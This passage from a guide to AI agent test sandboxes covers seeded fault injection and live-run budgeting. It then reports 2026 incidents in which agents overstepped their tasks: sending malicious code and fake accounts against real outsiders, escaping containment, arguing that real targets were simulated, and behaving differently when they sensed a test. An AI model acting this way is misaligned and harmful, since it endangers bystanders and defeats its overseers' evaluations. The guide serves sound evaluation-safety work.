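A paired run then shows the effect, and is easiest to interpret if the builder restores one feature at a time. Cursor sealed the project history and restricted the network at the same time, so we can't tell from its results how much each change contributed.

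#### Faults that repeat

Failures are harder to restore to a sandbox, because real ones happen at random, while a repeatable test must have the same ones on every run. A test can generate them from a seed, a number that determines a whole series of seemingly random choices, so the same seed always produces the same failures. A proxy such as the one in *WAREX* can insert them.

A single series of random numbers isn't enough, however. If the harness takes the next number at every call, one extra call early in the run shifts all the later faults, and two agents face different tests. The harness can avoid this by tying each fault to a particular call:

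the kth call to a tool fails if h(s, task, tool, k) < q

Here, s is the seed and q is the share of calls that should fail. The function h turns its inputs into a number between 0 and 1 that looks random, but the same inputs always give the same number. If two agents work on the same task with the same seed, the third call to the calendar tool fails for both or for neither. An agent that retries after a failed third call makes the fourth call, which has its own chance of success.

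Even a low fault rate affects many runs. If each call has a fault probability of q = 0.05, an agent that makes 20 calls has a 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64% chance of encountering at least one fault. A builder can estimate q from the real service's logs, and should test with several seeds so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky pattern of faults. Keeping some seeds unpublished stops developers from tuning an agent to known faults.

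Selective realism restores only the features that somebody has noticed are missing, so the builder still needs some evidence from the real system.

### One budget for cheap and live runs

Suppose a builder has 200 finished tasks and $6,000 for running them. A sandbox run costs $2, while a live run costs $50 because a person watches it, checks the result and restores the accounts.

| Purpose | Runs | Cost |
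|---|---|---|
| Sandbox with the simplification, 200 tasks five times | 1,000 | $2,000 |
| Sandbox without it, 200 tasks five times | 1,000 | $2,000 |
| Live system, 40 tasks drawn at random | 40 | $2,000 |

The 2,000 sandbox runs show what the simplification adds to the score. The live runs show how far the improved sandbox is from real use. For that comparison, the builder pairs each live run with one sandbox run on the same task, chosen in advance:

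| | Passed live | Failed live |
|---|---|---|
| Passed in the sandbox | 22 | 7 |
| Failed in the sandbox | 1 | 10 |

The agent passed 29 of the 40 tasks in the sandbox and 23 on the live system, a difference of 15 percentage points. The formula for paired runs gives a standard error of √(8 − 36/40) / 40 ≈ 0.067, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 28 points. If the agent scored 70% on all 200 tasks in the improved sandbox, the best estimate of its score on the live system is 55%, with a range of about 42% to 68%.

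That range is wide. Spending the whole $6,000 on 120 live runs would narrow it to about 9 points either way, but would reveal nothing about the simplification and would expose outsiders to three times as many runs. Narrowing it to 5 points either way with the paired method would take about 273 live runs, which would cost $13,650.

A small live sample is more useful for finding faults in the sandbox than for estimating the exact score. The seven tasks that the agent passed only in the sandbox are worth examining closely. Some of the live failures will be bad luck, but others may reveal a rule that the mock lacks or a page that the clone gets wrong, which the builder can then correct for all 200 tasks.

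The builder should draw the live tasks only from those that are safe to run, such as tasks that read public pages or change accounts the builder owns. The estimate then covers only such tasks. All of these sums are small compared with the cost of making the 200 tasks, which would have cost $100,000 at 10 hours per task and $50 an hour.

### When a realistic test reaches real people

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) learned in July 2026 that realistic test environments can harm outsiders. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a security exercise in a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters.

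In 10 of the 122 runs, agents acted against real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, which involved the fake accounts, the maintainer rejected the malicious code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but in several cases only an alert person prevented it.

| Model | Runs | Runs with actions against outsiders |
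|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

The overall rate of 8% is specific to this exercise. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. The agents had no instruction to leave outsiders alone. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

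Even if the rate were much lower, with each run having a 1% chance of harming an outsider, the chance of at least one such case would be 71% in 122 runs and 33% in 40. This is another reason to keep the live sample small.

The open internet connection also made the test a worse measurement. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so those runs were no longer independent. Resetting the sandbox could not have removed what was on the internet.

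#### Deliberate and accidental connections

Several other tests reached outsiders in 2026. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, distinguishes their causes. OpenAI's agents escaped their containment, Anthropic and Meta had connected tests to the internet by accident, and the UK institute had done so deliberately. He sees a lack of monitoring as the common failure. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, called the institute's experiment reasonable practice but agreed that it should have had purpose-built monitoring from the start.

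An accidental internet connection is especially risky because the agent may have been told that it has none. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) notes that in all four of the company's accidental cases, Claude had been told in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access. Finding these cases took a lot of work. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed one group of runs, and a second covered roughly 481 million, of which a model reviewed 9.2 million. An easy precaution is to have a small program in the sandbox try to reach an outside address before every run, and to block the run if the program connects when it shouldn't be able to.

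The UK institute now requires a reason each time it grants internet access, and is adding finer controls to its simulated networks. It is also introducing monitors that can block an action during a run, and extra checks that each task has a permitted solution. These changes follow the rule in AISI (2026) that the environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

Selective realism can reduce the conflict here too. The agents needed the internet mainly for tools, which a local copy or an allow-list would have supplied without giving them access to strangers' systems. Such a test may underestimate what an attacker could do by searching the whole web, but it is better for the builder to report that limit than to let an agent test its abilities on real targets.

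### What happened when the target was plainly real

Making a sandbox more realistic may not stop an agent from attacking people in it. In the October 2026 replay by Järviniemi and colleagues, adding evidence to the agent's notes that the maintainer was real did not lower the attack rate, even though Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as simulated.

Adding about four pieces of evidence led Mythos 5 to answer, more often than not, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But when it resumed the task with the same notes, it still attacked. Six of the seven models in this comparison showed a similar gap between what they said and what they did, though for some of them the gap depended on how the question was worded.

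The model often gave poor reasons for calling the maintainer simulated. For example, Mythos 5 concluded that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant. A human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one they observed supported the view that the target was simulated. They interpret this as motivated reasoning, in which the goal of finishing the task shapes the conclusion.

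The replay covers only one kind of exercise, but it gives builders good reason not to rely on realistic detail as a safeguard. An agent may recognise, when asked, that a person is real and still act as if it didn't know.

### How unrealistic details affect the result

Agents often look for signs that they are in a test. A mock may contain an obvious sign, such as the warning about disabled authentication in *CLAWSBENCH*'s Google mocks. In the UK institute's simulations, models checked whether a service's security certificate was genuine and whether its replies matched what the models knew of the real site.

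An agent may behave worse than usual when it recognises that it is in a simulation, or better when it recognises that its conduct is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues encountered both problems in a larger experiment with 100 simulated security exercises. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and how often it stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated.

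| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code (%) | Stated that tool results were fabricated (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60 | Under 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32 | 89 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | Under 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | Under 10 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3 | Under 10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | Under 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | Under 10 |

GPT-6 Astra's 32% is hard to interpret because the model nearly always correctly said that the results were artificial. Its actions still broke the task's limits, but it might act differently on a real network. The figure for Mythos 5 is stronger evidence, since that model rarely called its tool results fabricated and suspected an alignment test in only 2% of runs.

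The newer Claude models' low rates may mean that they behaved well because they recognised the alignment test. They suspected one far more often than Mythos 5 did. Anthropic found a related trend, a decrease in biased reasoning across its released models, and attributes it to changes in training, with some supporting evidence. Both explanations could be partly right, and the UK institute's data can't distinguish between them. Anthropic has an interest in the training explanation because it is more favourable.

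A sandbox that makes an attack unrealistically difficult can make a model look safer than it is. When models gave reasons for holding back, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, while the newer Claude models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra mostly said that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5's rate of 0% might therefore rise in an environment with fewer obstacles.

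A builder can measure how often an agent recognises a test by searching its reasoning for signs of this and by asking it afterwards what it thought the test was for. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test itself in 2% of cases, but identified the purpose in 45% when asked. If one detail gives the test away, such as a warning or an empty inbox, the builder can remove it and run the same tasks again. A change in behaviour shows that the detail mattered. If the behaviour stays the same, the agent may have found another clue, so the builder has to check whether the agent became less suspicious.
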